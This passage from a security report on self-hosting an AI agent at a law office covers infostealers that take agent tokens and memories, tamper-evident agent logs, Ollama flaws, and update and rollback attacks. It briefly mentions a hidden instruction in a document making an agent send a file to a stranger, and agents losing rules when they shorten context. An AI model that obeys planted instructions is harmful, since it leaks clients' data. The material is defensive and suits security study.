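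Restarting the server removes malware that exists only in memory, and verified start-up can expose some of the changes that remain. The firmware blocks start-up software that lacks an accepted signature. Another computer can also request a signed copy of the start-up records from the server's TPM and compare them with the expected values. Each request includes a new random number that the TPM must also sign, which prevents an intruder from resending an old, clean report.

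The records usually cover the firmware and the core of the operating system, but not the ordinary files that load afterwards. A malicious script that runs at every start, or an extra instruction for the model, would not change the records. Some systems check every program file, but then the expected values change with every update, and an office that gets a warning after each update will soon ignore the warnings. The check also runs only at restarts, which may be months apart on a stable server.

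If the agent runs in its own virtual machine, an intruder who takes over that machine doesn't get access to the inference server's memory or disk key. A flaw in the software that separates virtual machines could give the intruder that access, so separate physical computers are safer. If the office has suitable hardware, a trusted execution environment can also protect a program's memory from an intruder with root access.

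Separating two machines gives little protection if both accept the same password. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes intruders who took over a web server in September 2026. On the first day, security software stopped every program they tried to run. The next day they switched to commands that an AI had apparently written, and within minutes they were collecting passwords and moving to other machines. An intruder on the agent's machine can also send any request the agent is allowed to send, including searches of every client's files if the agent has that access.

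### Malware that takes an agent's files

The known thefts from self-hosted agents required much less than root access. Infostealers are programs that copy passwords, browser cookies and interesting files from a computer and send them to a criminal. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a security firm that tracks this malware, found that one had taken the files of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, from a user's own computer.

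| File | What the thief got |
|---|---|
| openclaw.json | The owner's email address and a token for connecting to the agent |
| device.json | The private key with which the device proves its identity |
| soul.md | The agent's standing instructions, including to be "bold with internal actions" |
| AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md | The agent's working notes and memories |

If the agent's port is open to the internet, a thief can use the token to connect to it remotely (The Hacker News, 2026). Hudson Rock thinks the memory files probably contained private messages and calendar entries, and warns of a "total compromise" of the owner's digital identity. The firm predicts this from the stolen files and doesn't report what the thief did with them.

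The malware found OpenClaw by chance while searching for certain file types and folder names, and had no feature designed to target it. According to Hudson Rock's *AI Agents’ Most Downloaded Skill Is Discovered to Be an Infostealer*, it succeeded because agents of this kind often store tokens and memories as plain text, which any program running under the owner's account can read. Keeping a private key in a TPM would have prevented the malware from copying the key off the machine, but the malware would still have taken the memories.

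Hudson Rock expected malware developers to start looking for agents deliberately, and within months they did. BlackFog (2026) found that a program called Bee Stealer collects data directly from the coding agents Codex and Claude. The service behind it also uses AI to write a short profile of each victim from the stolen data, which helps criminals pick out valuable targets, probably including law firms. Symantec warned in October that new versions of another program, Aoki, can steal access keys from several AI coding assistants (Coker, 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*).

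Using a provider doesn't keep this malware away, because it runs on the user's own computer. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Arntz, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that infostealers are taking the cookies that keep people signed in to Claude, and that thieves then use up the victims' paid allowance. Okta, which sells login systems, examined a free sample of stolen data from 5,871 infected machines, which criminals released in August 2026. One victim, whose ChatGPT session was in the sample, had downloaded a doctored copy of a computer game.

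That sample was 7 gigabytes, or about 1.2 megabytes per machine. Thieves who work on this scale take small files, so an agent's tokens and notes are at much greater risk than a document index of many gigabytes. A provider can end a thief's access to a hosted account by cancelling the stolen cookie, but a self-hoster whose notes about a client are stolen has no way to make them private again. Gen Digital found both tokens and private context in agents' local folders, and some hosted assistants keep such folders too.

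All these cases involve personal computers. They are good evidence that thieves want agents' files, but they don't show how often anyone gains root access to an office's model server.

### A log of four entries

An intruder who wants to stay will try to erase the record of how they got in. A program can make this harder by linking log entries with hashes. In this small example, a number stands for the text of each entry. The program calculates an entry's hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry's number, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

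| Entry | Number | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens a contract | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Lawyer approves a letter | 30 | 17 |
| 3. Agent sends the letter | 45 | 67 |
| 4. Unknown user gains root access | 80 | 64 |

Suppose the intruder edits entry 2, changing its number to 31. Its hash should now be 18, so the stored 17 shows the edit. If the intruder corrects that hash, the third must change to 74 and the fourth to 16. Real logs use SHA-256 instead of this simple arithmetic.

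*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple log of this kind, with a program that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. The program catches an edit that leaves the later hashes unchanged, but the hash function is public, so an intruder with root access can change entry 2, recalculate every later hash and pass the check. The chain protects the record only if someone else has a copy of a later hash. If the office's accountant wrote down 64 as the hash after four entries and the log now shows 16 there, the log has been altered.

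### Keys that the server erases

Schneier and Kelsey solved the problem of recalculation in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) with a key that changes after every entry. The server and a trusted machine start with the same secret key. The server uses it to compute an authentication code for the hash of entry 1. Only someone with the key can make or check this code. The server then hashes the key to get the next key and erases the old one.

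After four entries, only key 5 remains on the server. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives then can't recover keys 1 to 4 or make a valid code for an altered entry. The trusted machine still has the original secret, so it can recompute every key to check the log. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from its authentication key, so the intruder can't read the old entries either.

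This works only if the server records the attack and erases the key before the intruder can interfere. Ordinary Linux logging systems put events in a queue and process them slightly later, which leaves a short gap that attackers have exploited. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Nitro, which closes the gap by computing the code as soon as the event happens.

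The intruder can still cut off the end of the log. If they delete entries 3 and 4, the first two still have valid codes, and the log looks as if the server had crashed after the letter was approved. They can't add new entries after the first two, because entry 3 would need key 3, which no longer exists on the server. The deletion becomes obvious once the trusted machine is due to receive another entry. In some systems, though, the intruder can hide it by restoring an old code that was stored beside the log. Nitro encrypts its stored codes to prevent this, and it detected the tampering every time Zhao and colleagues simulated such an attack.

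No such method can stop an intruder from writing false new entries. With key 5, they can add a valid fifth entry reporting that nothing unusual happened. Schneier and Kelsey accept that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover. Their scheme preserves the evidence of how the intruder got in, unless the intruder deletes it.

### Sending copies to another computer

Preventing deletion requires a copy that the intruder can't reach. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that were often offline, and noted that a machine with a constant, reliable connection could send each entry elsewhere as it was written. They mention that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder couldn't delete the entries over the network.

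The law office has a constant connection inside its own building, so it can send every log entry immediately to a cheap computer in a locked cupboard. That computer should accept new entries but no commands to change or delete old ones. It needs its own administrator password, which must not be stored on the server, or an intruder could log in and erase the copies. The retailer's attackers needed only minutes, and if the server sends its entries only once an hour, an intruder can delete up to an hour of evidence.

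The log computer should also raise an alarm if the server stops sending entries. It can't detect that a new entry is false, but other records may contradict a false entry. If the router's log shows 40 gigabytes leaving the building at midnight and the server's log shows nothing, the server's log is probably wrong.

A partner, not the contractor, should hold the password for the log computer. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the server is honest until someone takes it over, but the contractor has had root access since the first day and could have kept a false log from the start. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) deals with this harder case by treating the machine that keeps the log as untrustworthy throughout. After each event, the machine must publish a signed hash of the whole log so far, and outside auditors regularly make it prove that the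 latest version of the log contains everything in the earlier ones.

With a simple chain, an auditor would have to read every entry between two versions. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. In the four-entry example, the program would hash entries 1 and 2 together, hash 3 and 4 together, and then hash the two results to get a single number for the whole log. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the program supplies only the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of the first pair. Doubling the number of entries adds one more hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, the proof was 3 kilobytes, while a chain might need 800 megabytes.

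The office doesn't need the tree. At 1,000 events a day, it would take 219 years to reach 80 million, and any laptop can check a chain of a few hundred thousand entries. The office still needs the auditor because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, even good mathematics doesn't reveal tampering if nobody examines the log.

### What it costs to keep the record

Hashing takes very little time. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library, takes 22 microseconds to add an event to a hash chain, compared with 0.24 microseconds for a plain list. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for a fuller record of each action. An agent usually waits at least tens of milliseconds for its model, so neither delay matters.

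Making sure the record survives a crash is slower. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a system that decides whether an agent may use a tool. Oathpost saves each decision to disk before it replies, and gives no permission if it can't. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached the agent's side was in the log. When Shaw used a faster setting that reports success before the data is safely on disk, database crashes lost seven decisions in five runs. Every chain still passed its check, because losing the newest entries leaves the rest of the chain valid.

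On Shaw's laptop, the safer setting allowed about 58 decisions a second for one customer, far more than five people need. The greater drawback is that the agent stops when the log fails. The office could block only sending mail and deleting files during a failure, and let the agent keep reading documents while someone repairs the log. In Shaw's tests, the log recorded 287 requests that never got an answer, so an entry that permits an action doesn't prove that the agent carried it out.

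Shaw tested breakdowns but did not test intruders. Someone with root access on the agent's machine could skip the request for permission and send mail with the agent's password. To prevent this, the office can move the password to a separate computer that sends mail on the agent's behalf and logs every message. The intruder could still ask that computer to send mail, but the message would appear in the log.

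Recording everything the operating system does takes much more processing. Zhao and colleagues found that under heavy load, an earlier tamper-evident system called QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its entries, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. They ran these stress tests on machines with 36 processor cores, so a small office would lose far less with either system. The office can also limit its logs to events such as logins, commands run with root access, changes to the model's files and every use of the agent's riskier tools.

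### What an agent's log should contain

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight fields for each action. For a letter that the law office's agent sends to a client, the fields might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes to email a draft to the client |
| Policy check | The recipient is new, so a lawyer must approve |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what text they saw |
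| Execution | The address and attachment actually sent |
| Effects | The mail server accepted the message |
| Context | Hashes of the documents the model had read |
| Code | Versions of the agent and its add-ons |
| Delegation | Which other agent asked for this, if any |

If the intent and the execution differ, that suggests something changed the message on the way. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send a file to a stranger, the context field helps the contractor find the document that contained it. Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In tests on artificial incidents, searching the fields for actions that a safety rule had evaluated returned only correct results, while barely 1% of text search results were correct.

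*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents shorten long conversations to save space, and may drop a rule such as "never write to the other side" when they do. The log should therefore show which rules remain after each shortening. A thousand log entries of 512 bytes each take up only half a megabyte, although the full text of the documents would add more.

Privacy is a bigger problem than storage. A complete log is another copy of the office's most sensitive material, and it shows when each lawyer worked and on what. An opponent in a lawsuit could demand it. Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the risk by keeping only hashes and basic details, such as the tool and the time, in the chain. They encrypt the full text separately, with a different key for each event, so the office can show an investigator three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.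 The office can also delete the encrypted text when it closes a client's file, and the chain will still pass its check.

They acknowledge that this protects the office only when the investigator cooperates. A court can order the office to hand over the key from which it derives all the others. Even without the text, the unencrypted details can be revealing if they show, for example, forty searches of one client's folder the night before a merger. The office should keep the encrypted text for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and the hashes for longer. But if it discovers an intrusion after four months, it may have already deleted the best evidence.

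The model's reasoning is best left out of the logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because it varies between models and may contain private information. The action the model proposed is usually enough to find out what an intruder did.

### Who watches at a provider

A provider employs people to watch its systems around the clock, and it can see activity across many customers, while a law office sees only its own server. If a thousand stolen accounts suddenly behave in the same way, the provider may spot the pattern long before any of the victims finds the malware.

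False alarms limit the value of automatic alerts. Suppose a rule never misses an intrusion but raises one false alarm a month, and the office has a 2% chance of an intrusion each year. The office will get about 600 false alarms for every real one, and the partner who receives them will stop responding. The office should choose signals that almost never occur by accident. One such signal is the use of a decoy password that appears to open another computer. That computer raises the alarm, so an intruder on the server can't suppress it.

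Insiders are a problem for both providers and self-hosting offices. A provider's administrator may have root access to the data of thousands of customers, though a large company can give control of the logs to a different team. A small office can do the same by having a partner control the log computer. The important difference is that the office can inspect all its own records, while a provider decides which records to show its customers, as Microsoft did before the Storm-0558 intrusion.

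Crosby and Wallach's method would let customers check that a provider hadn't rewritten its record of who opened their data. Apple's and Google's public records of approved software don't show what administrators do with ordinary stored chats. Until providers offer customers an access record they can check this way, customers have to trust the provider's word that no employee has looked at their data.

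### Measuring how long intruders stay

Nobody yet knows how long small self-hosters usually take to notice an intruder, or whether they usually notice at all. Incident reports make detection look faster than it is because they leave out intrusions that nobody found. If intruders break into 100 offices, and 20 offices discover them after five days while the other 80 never do, the reports will show a typical delay of five days.

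Researchers could avoid this by staging the intrusions. With the owners' consent, a test team would gain root access to each server at an unannounced time in the following six months. It would carry out a fixed set of harmless steps, such as creating an administrator account, reading a decoy file and changing one of the model's instructions. The researchers would record how long each owner took to notice and how many had not noticed after 90 days.

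Because every participant would experience an intrusion, the study could be much smaller than one that waits for real attacks. If 30% of owners with ordinary logs and 50% of those given a separate log computer noticed the intrusion within a week, a study with about 93 owners in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Volunteers who know a test is coming would be more alert than usual, so owners would notice a smaller share of real intrusions. Running the same steps against providers would be harder to arrange. Anthropic's account of how quickly it noticed Cathedral's intrusion describes a single case and comes from the company itself.

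Stolen data could provide a rougher measure sooner. AI providers could check how many of the access tokens in a collection like the one Okta examined still worked 30 days after the theft. A token that still worked would almost certainly belong to someone who didn't know it had been stolen. Some tokens would have expired on their own, so the check couldn't show how many owners had noticed the theft.

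## Updates: neglected, poisoned and rolled back

Updates fix many of the flaws that let intruders into a server, but installing them carries risks too. If the law office never installs updates, it keeps every flaw that attackers already know about. But installing each update as soon as it comes out means the office will eventually get a version that is broken or that an attacker has tampered with. An attacker may also roll the server back to an old version, restoring flaws the office had already fixed.

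Precautions against one of these dangers tend to make another worse. Waiting a week to install an update gives other people time to discover whether it is malicious, but if the update fixes a security flaw, attackers can exploit that flaw in the meantime.

### A fix that nobody announced

Even careful owners could miss the fix for Bleeding Llama, the flaw that lets a stranger copy parts of an Ollama server's memory. Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1, but the release notes don't mention a security fix. The notes, reproduced in repo1.dso.mil's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, list support for Nvidia's Nemotron models, better memory use and a new setting to turn off automatic downloads.

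| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 24 or 25 February | Ollama releases version 0.17.1 with the fix |
| 26 February | Cyera warns Ollama that an unmarked fix leaves users unaware of the urgency |
| 28 April | The flaw receives a CVE number, its entry in the public catalogue of flaws |
| 2 May | Cyera publishes a technical description |
| 5 May | Cyera publishes a security advisory |

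Sources differ on the release date. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) gives 25 February, while *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) gives 24 February. Time zones could explain the difference. Cyera's timeline has Ollama sharing a proposed fix on 25 February, which fits the later date better, but it also has an entry for 29 February, a date that didn't exist in 2026. An article about Cyera's discovery gives 1 May, which can't be right because CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, had already listed version 0.17.5 in a 29 April advisory on other Ollama flaws.

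If 25 February is correct, 66 days passed before the technical description appeared. Ollama publishes its source code, so anyone could meanwhile compare the old and new versions and work out what the change was for. The change's title, "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid", was a strong hint. Owners had less information. Many organisations use scanners that check installed programs against the CVE catalogue, and Hartmann points out that these had nothing to report until late April. Cyera had asked MITRE, which runs the catalogue, for a CVE number on 2 March, but eventually turned to another organisation, Echo, which assigned one within two days.

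A developer can have good reason to keep quiet about a fix, since announcing it also tells attackers where to look, but silence protects users only if most of them update anyway. Ollama updates itself on Windows and Macs, but someone has to update a Linux server like the law office's by hand. A contractor with a few hours a month could reasonably have skipped a release that seemed to be about Nemotron.

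Even automatic updates were unreliable. The notes for version 0.17.4 told users of 0.17.1 that they would not receive the new version automatically and had to download it again. This affected users who had promptly installed the fix for Bleeding Llama. Version 0.18.0 fixed another bug that turned off automatic downloads when users reset the app's settings. The contractor should check which version is running rather than rely on the updater, and restart the server after each update, because the old program stays in memory until then.

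Large organisations fall behind too. A page on repo1.dso.mil is a request to update the copy of Ollama in a US military software repository from version 0.12.11 straight to 0.24.0. That copy must still have had the flaw in mid-May, although the request doesn't show whether anyone was running it.

### Three hundred new flaws a day

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws.

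That is roughly 310 new flaws a day, of which attackers will use four or five. If one in a thousand concerns software on the law office's server, the contractor would have had about 100 to read about by mid-November, including one or two dangerous ones. Installing updates on a schedule takes less time than studying 100 flaws to find the dangerous ones.

Severity scores don't reliably identify those two. Bleeding Llama scores 9.1 out of 10, and Cyera called it "immediately and broadly exploitable". But on 10 May EPSS, a statistical forecast, gave it only a 0.1% chance of being exploited within 30 days, lower than for about seven in ten flaws, according to GCVE's *Ollama heap out-of-bounds read in GGUF tensor parsing leaks server process memory* (2026). The same record includes a 4 May assessment by the US agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation.

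The forecast offers little reassurance because it was based on only a few days of evidence. NewMaxx notes that the attack causes no crash and leaves no error in the server's log, so an owner whose unpatched server was open to the internet should replace any keys stored on it, even without evidence of an attack.

There is little evidence on how quickly attackers exploit new flaws in AI servers. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoys showed how soon attackers find a server and how fast they improve their tools, but not how long an owner has to install an update before attacks begin. In the ToolShell campaign, attacks began a day before Microsoft released its first patch, so no update schedule could have prevented the first ones.

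Sometimes there is no update to install. In May 2025, a researcher reported a flaw that lets a stranger crash an Ollama server. More than thirteen months later, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed it as still unfixed. Its only suggested remedy is to restrict who can interact with the program. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026) describes another flaw, published in July 2026, in which a model file smaller than a kilobyte can crash the server. NewMaxx's advice to restrict access first and update second is sound because a closed port also protects against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

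### The updater that accepted any file

The lawyers' Windows laptops may also run Ollama, where the updater itself was dangerous. The Windows app regularly checks Ollama's website for a new version, then downloads and installs it without the user's approval. Before running a downloaded file, the app calls a function that should check the file's digital signature, but this function always reported success, whatever the file contained. The Mac version checked signatures properly.

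A second flaw let an attacker choose where the file was saved. The website's response includes an ETag, a short label that identifies the version, and the app used this label in the download folder's name. In a file path, two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder". An attacker could put several of these in the label to place the file in the Windows Startup folder, whose programs run every time the user logs in. The app was designed to delete any file that failed the signature check, but no file ever failed.

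An attacker first has to control the response that the app receives. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* gives three ways to do that: breaking into Ollama's update system, changing settings on the victim's computer, or intercepting the connection with a forged certificate. Hartmann thinks an attacker could manage it on hotel or conference Wi-Fi, but the attacker would still need a certificate that the laptop accepts. Breaking into Ollama's update system is the most worrying route, because one break-in could have reached every Windows user with automatic updates turned on.

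Ollama has since fixed both flaws. The security firm Striga reported them in January, and CERT Polska made them public on 29 April after the developers failed to provide details. The fix went into Ollama's code on 11 May, and pkg.go.dev's *ollama* (2026) dates version 0.23.3, the first finished release to contain it, to 13 May. Users therefore had no update for two weeks after the flaws became public. The release notes describe the fix only as "app: harden update flows", in a list with five other changes.

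Some descriptions of the flaws are now misleading. Help Net Security and NewMaxx, writing before the release, called them unpatched. NVD's *CVE-2026-42249 Detail*, last modified on 17 June, still doesn't name a fixed version. This matters because the standard advice in May was to turn off automatic downloads, and a lawyer who followed it and never heard about 0.23.3 has missed every later fix as well.

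The new updater checks that the file has a valid Windows signature from Ollama Inc. It also hashes the label before using it in a folder name, and rejects file names that lead outside the download folder. Anyone on an older version should download the new one by hand and check its signature, because the old updater would fetch it without checking anything.

The office's Linux server never had these two flaws, but Ollama's usual installation command for Linux downloads a script and runs it immediately, so the contractor has no chance to inspect it or compare hashes. Downloading a specific version first takes a few minutes longer but gives the contractor that chance.

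### Poisoned packages and the case for waiting

A signature check stops an attacker who replaces a file on its way to the office. It doesn't help if the attacker gets into the developer's account and publishes a malicious version there. Python software is especially exposed because a typical AI program depends on dozens of smaller packages by different people. Most come from PyPI, a public site where developers upload their work. An attacker who steals one maintainer's access token can upload a new version containing malicious code, and any computer set to fetch the latest version will install it.

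NewMaxx lists two such compromises of AI software in April 2026. One involved Xinference, a program for running models, and the other Lightning, a library for training them. An office that uses neither directly may still install a poisoned package as part of other software.

Waiting a few days before installing an update is a simple defence. Security firms inspect new packages, and thousands of users install them within hours, so somebody will often notice a malicious version before the wait ends. If everyone waited a week, discovery would depend on the security firms alone, but a five-person office has little influence on that.

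How long to wait before installing an update depends on how exposed the server is. Suppose the office receives 50 updates a year, one release in 10,000 is malicious, and people discover half of the remaining malicious releases each day. Suppose also that two of the 50 updates each fix a flaw that attackers would use. Once such an update is out, an open server without it has a 0.1% chance per day of an attack through that flaw, and a server behind a login has a 0.01% chance.

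| Days waited | Yearly risk from malicious updates | Total risk, open server | Total risk, server behind a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.45% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.13% | 0.53% | 0.17% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.83% | 0.11% |
| 7 | Under 0.01% | 1.40% | 0.14% |
| 30 | Almost 0% | 6.00% | 0.60% |

With these invented figures, the best wait is one day for the open server and four days for the one strangers can't reach. Thees­cond server gains more from waiting because the flaws are harder to use against it, while a poisoned package does the same damage to both. A month's delay, shown in the last row, is worse for both than no delay.

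An office could sensibly wait a week before installing ordinary updates and install security fixes at once, but this relies on developers to say which updates are security fixes, and Ollama didn't. Still, with a fixed seven-day wait, the contractor would have installed 0.17.1 on 4 March, two months before Cyera explained the flaw. Someone who updated only when there seemed to be a reason might have waited until May.

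Some malicious versions go undetected for longer than any reasonable delay. The backdoor in XZ Utils, for example, went unnoticed for about five weeks after its first release. Waiting also doesn't help against an attack like the one on Ollama's Windows updater, where the attacker may send the malicious file to a single victim and nobody else sees it. The office needs signatures to protect against that kind of attack.

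### An old version with a valid signature

In a rollback attack, the attacker sends the victim an old, properly signed version of a program and then exploits its known flaw. This can work because a signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed program. For example, Ollama 0.17.0 has the Bleeding Llama flaw, but a genuinely signed installer for it would still pass a check that looks only at the publisher's name. The bitpixie attack on BitLocker uses an old Microsoft start-up program in this way.

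Several software distributors use The Update Framework, an open design for preventing poisoned and rolled-back updates. The developer publishes signed lists alongside the software, and the user's computer checks them before downloading a program. Each list has a version number and an expiry date. Separate keys sign the lists, so one stolen key is not enough to pass off a malicious file.

| Role | What its key signs | What a thief can do with this key alone |
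|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the other roles may use | Replace the other keys, unless the design requires several root signatures |
| Targets | The hash and size of each program file | Nothing, because computers also check the two lists below |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the other lists belong together | Very little |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Hide new updates by presenting the current snapshot as the latest |

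The root keys are the most valuable, so the developer keeps them offline and usually requires signatures from several people. The timestamp key has to stay on an internet-connected computer because it signs something new every day or so. A thief is most likely to get this key, but can't use it alone to pass off a malicious file as genuine.

Suppose version 7 of an inference server has a flaw that version 8 fixes, and the developer numbers each set of signed lists to match the software. The office has installed version 8, and its server has stored that number. An attacker who controls the connection then sends the original signed lists for version 7. The signatures are valid and the hash matches the old file, but the server rejects the file because 7 is lower than 8.

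The stored number doesn't help if the office is still on version 7, because the server rejects only lower numbers and the attacker can keep sending the version 7 lists. The expiry date protects against this. If the timestamp is valid for one day and the attacker starts blocking new ones on Monday, the server will report an error on Tuesday. It still can't fetch version 8 through the blocked connection, but the contractor will know that something is wrong.

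A newly installed server has no stored version number, so it also relies on expiry dates. So does a server restored from an old backup, which may have 6 recorded as the highest version it has seen. An intruder with root access can edit the stored number.

The framework doesn't check whether software is malicious, so if the developer signs a malicious version 9 with the right keys, every computer will accept it. A small office can't make its suppliers adopt the framework, but it can copy the most useful rule. The contractor can keep a list of the lowest acceptable version of each program, with the reason, and check it before installing anything. For Ollama, the entry would be at least 0.17.1 on the server and 0.23.3 on the Windows laptops.

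### Going back without losing the fix

Sometimes the owner has good reason to return to an earlier version. If version 8 fixes the security flaw but makes the model ignore tables in contracts, reinstalling version 7 would restore the model's ability to read tables but also bring back the flaw. Resetting the stored version number so that the server accepts version 7 would also remove the protection against an attacker who sends that version. The safe solution is a version 9 that combines the old behaviour with the fix, and it passes every check because its number is higher.

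Only the developer can publish a genuine version 9, but an owner can often get the same result by changing a setting. In August 2026 Ollama changed its default repeat penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words it has already written. The default went from 1.1 to 1.0, which turns the penalty off, according to release notes copied on lazycat.cloud (2026). The same release fixed a case where Ollama skipped the hash check on part of a downloaded model. An office that preferred the old answers could install the release for its security fix and set the penalty back to 1.1.

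If no setting helps, the owner can look for an older version that contains the important fixes. In *Nemotron3 super 120Gb on ollama v0.30.x-v0.31.2 is broken* (2026), a user reports that Ollama versions from 0.30 onward garbled a Nemotron model's tool requests. After the user returned to 0.24.0, all 20 test requests worked. Version 0.24.0 includes the fixes for Bleeding Llama and the Windows updater, so it was a much safer choice than 0.17.0. It still lacks every fix made since May, so the user should treat it as temporary and keep the server off the open internet.

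A two-slot installation makes a bad update easier to undo. The drive has two areas for system software, A and B. While the server runs version 7 from slot A, the updater writes version 8 into slot B and then restarts the server from there. If the new version doesn't start properly, the server returns to slot A without anyone having to repair it. Android phones commonly work this way, as does Flatcar, a version of Linux for servers. The model's weights can stay outside the slots, so the office doesn't need a second copy of a 17.5-gigabyte model.

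Rolling back a failed update conflicts with the rule that version numbers may only rise. If the server raised its minimum version to 8 as soon as it installed 8, and 8 then failed, it could not start the working copy of 7. The server should therefore raise the minimum only after version 8 has run successfully for a while. An attacker could still force it back to 7 during that trial, so the trial should last days, not months.

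An automatic check can confirm that the server starts, answers a question and requires a password, but it won't detect that the model has begun to miss termination clauses. To catch that, the contractor needs to test the model on a small set of old contracts with known answers before the trial ends.

### Pinning the model, the server and everything else

Pinning means telling a system to use one exact version instead of the latest. A model's name is not enough to pin it, because the publisher can change the file behind the name. In early 2026 some Qwen3.5 models produced repetitive output, and Ollama wrote in the notes for version 0.17.5 that users might have to download the models again under the same names. Two offices with "qwen3.5:35b" on their servers could therefore have different files.

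Ollama keeps a short list for each model with the hashes of its weights, chat template and settings. The contractor can remove the ambiguity by recording the hash of that list, which changes if any of them does. A lock file similarly records the version and hash of every Python package, so reinstalling gets the same files even if someone has since uploaded a poisoned version.

Updating the software that runs a model can change its answers even when the weights stay the same. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists five finished releases between 29 October and 21 November, and several changed how existing models respond. Since 3 November, programs that use Ollama's OpenAI-style interface without choosing a temperature get the model's own setting instead of 1.0, which changes how random the answers are. The 9 November release stopped one part of that interface from silently cutting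 off text that was too long. An office that had sent long contracts through it would want that update urgently, even though the update doesn't protect against intruders.

If each release took two hours to test, those five would have taken ten hours, more than the contractor works in a month. Installing one release a month, after the waiting period, is more realistic, with an exception for a flaw that somebody could reach from the office network.

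When an update goes wrong, it matters which part the contractor takes back.

| Part returned to an earlier version | Security risk | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Usually low, because they contain no program | Answers lose later improvements |
| Inference server | High, because old flaws return | Newer models may not load |
| Document index | Low, if the index program stays current | Recently added documents may disappear from searches |
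| Agent tools | High, because old flaws and old permissions return | The tools may no longer fit the mail system or the server |

The weights are the easiest part to revert, since the contractor can keep two models on the drive and switch between them in seconds. Reverting the server is harder, partly because models and servers depend on each other. For example, server version 0.17.5 was the first that could run Qwen3.5 models imported from GGUF files, so an office that went back to 0.17.4 could no longer run them.

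The document index causes the most confusion. A separate small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the index finds passages by comparing these lists. If an update replaces that model, the old and new lists can't be compared, and searches will return irrelevant passages without an error message. The updated index program may also have converted its database to a format that the earlier version can't open. The contractor should copy the index before the update and, after rolling back, add the documents that arrived since the copy was made. Rebuilding the whole index would take about 33 minutes for 100,000 passages at 50 a second.

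Rolling back an update cannot recall a letter that a faulty agent has already emailed. Restoring an old version of a tool may also restore permissions that the office removed for good reason, such as access to every client's folder.

A record of combinations that worked makes all this easier. Each entry might list the model's hash, the server's version, the hash of the small model behind the index and each tool's version. If the contractor then changes one part at a time, they can tell which one caused a problem.

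### When the provider installs the update

A provider's staff find out that 0.17.1 was a security release, so its customers don't have to. The provider can also try an update on ten servers out of a thousand and stop if something breaks. The law office has one server, so every update reaches all its users at once, unless the contractor tries it first on a spare laptop.

The drawback for customers is that providers seldom announce each change to their server software, so a lawyer who notices worse summaries on Tuesday may not know whether anything changed on Monday. Dated versions of a model help, but they normally keep only the weights unchanged, and the Ollama releases show how much the surrounding software can alter an answer. A poisoned package at the provider could also expose the prompts of thousands of customers, none of whom could have chosen to delay the update by a week.

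Self-hosting a program doesn't automatically give control over when it changes. Ollama's Windows app installs updates silently, much as a provider would, unless the user turns the feature off. Since version 0.22.1, its list of recommended models has changed without an app update. The office gets that control only if the contractor turns these features off, and then someone has to remember to install updates by hand.

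Self-hosting gives a contractor who will do that every month a useful choice between updating quickly and updating cautiously. If nobody will, automatic updates are the better option now that Ollama has repaired the updater, because a small risk of a bad update is better than leaving a server on the same version for a year.

### Data that would set the waiting time

Choosing the best delay requires the distributions of how long malicious releases go undiscovered and how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its fix appears. PyPI could supply much of the data for the first, because it has records of when each package was uploaded and when staff removed it. If 95 of 100 malicious releases were removed within three days, the true share would probably lie within about four percentage points of 95%. That figure would still be too optimistic, because it would leave out malicious releases that nobody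 has discovered.

The second is harder to measure for AI servers alone. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, researchers would have to follow more than 7,000 flaws to find 100 that were exploited. Inference servers don't have nearly that many, so researchers would have to include flaws in similar software, such as web servers and databases. Decoys could help show whether attackers have used a particular flaw. Bleeding Llama requires an unusual sequence of three requests, which Elzer and colleagues could look for in their decoys' logs. But those decoys started on 29 June, too late to show whether anyone used the flaw before Cyera described it.

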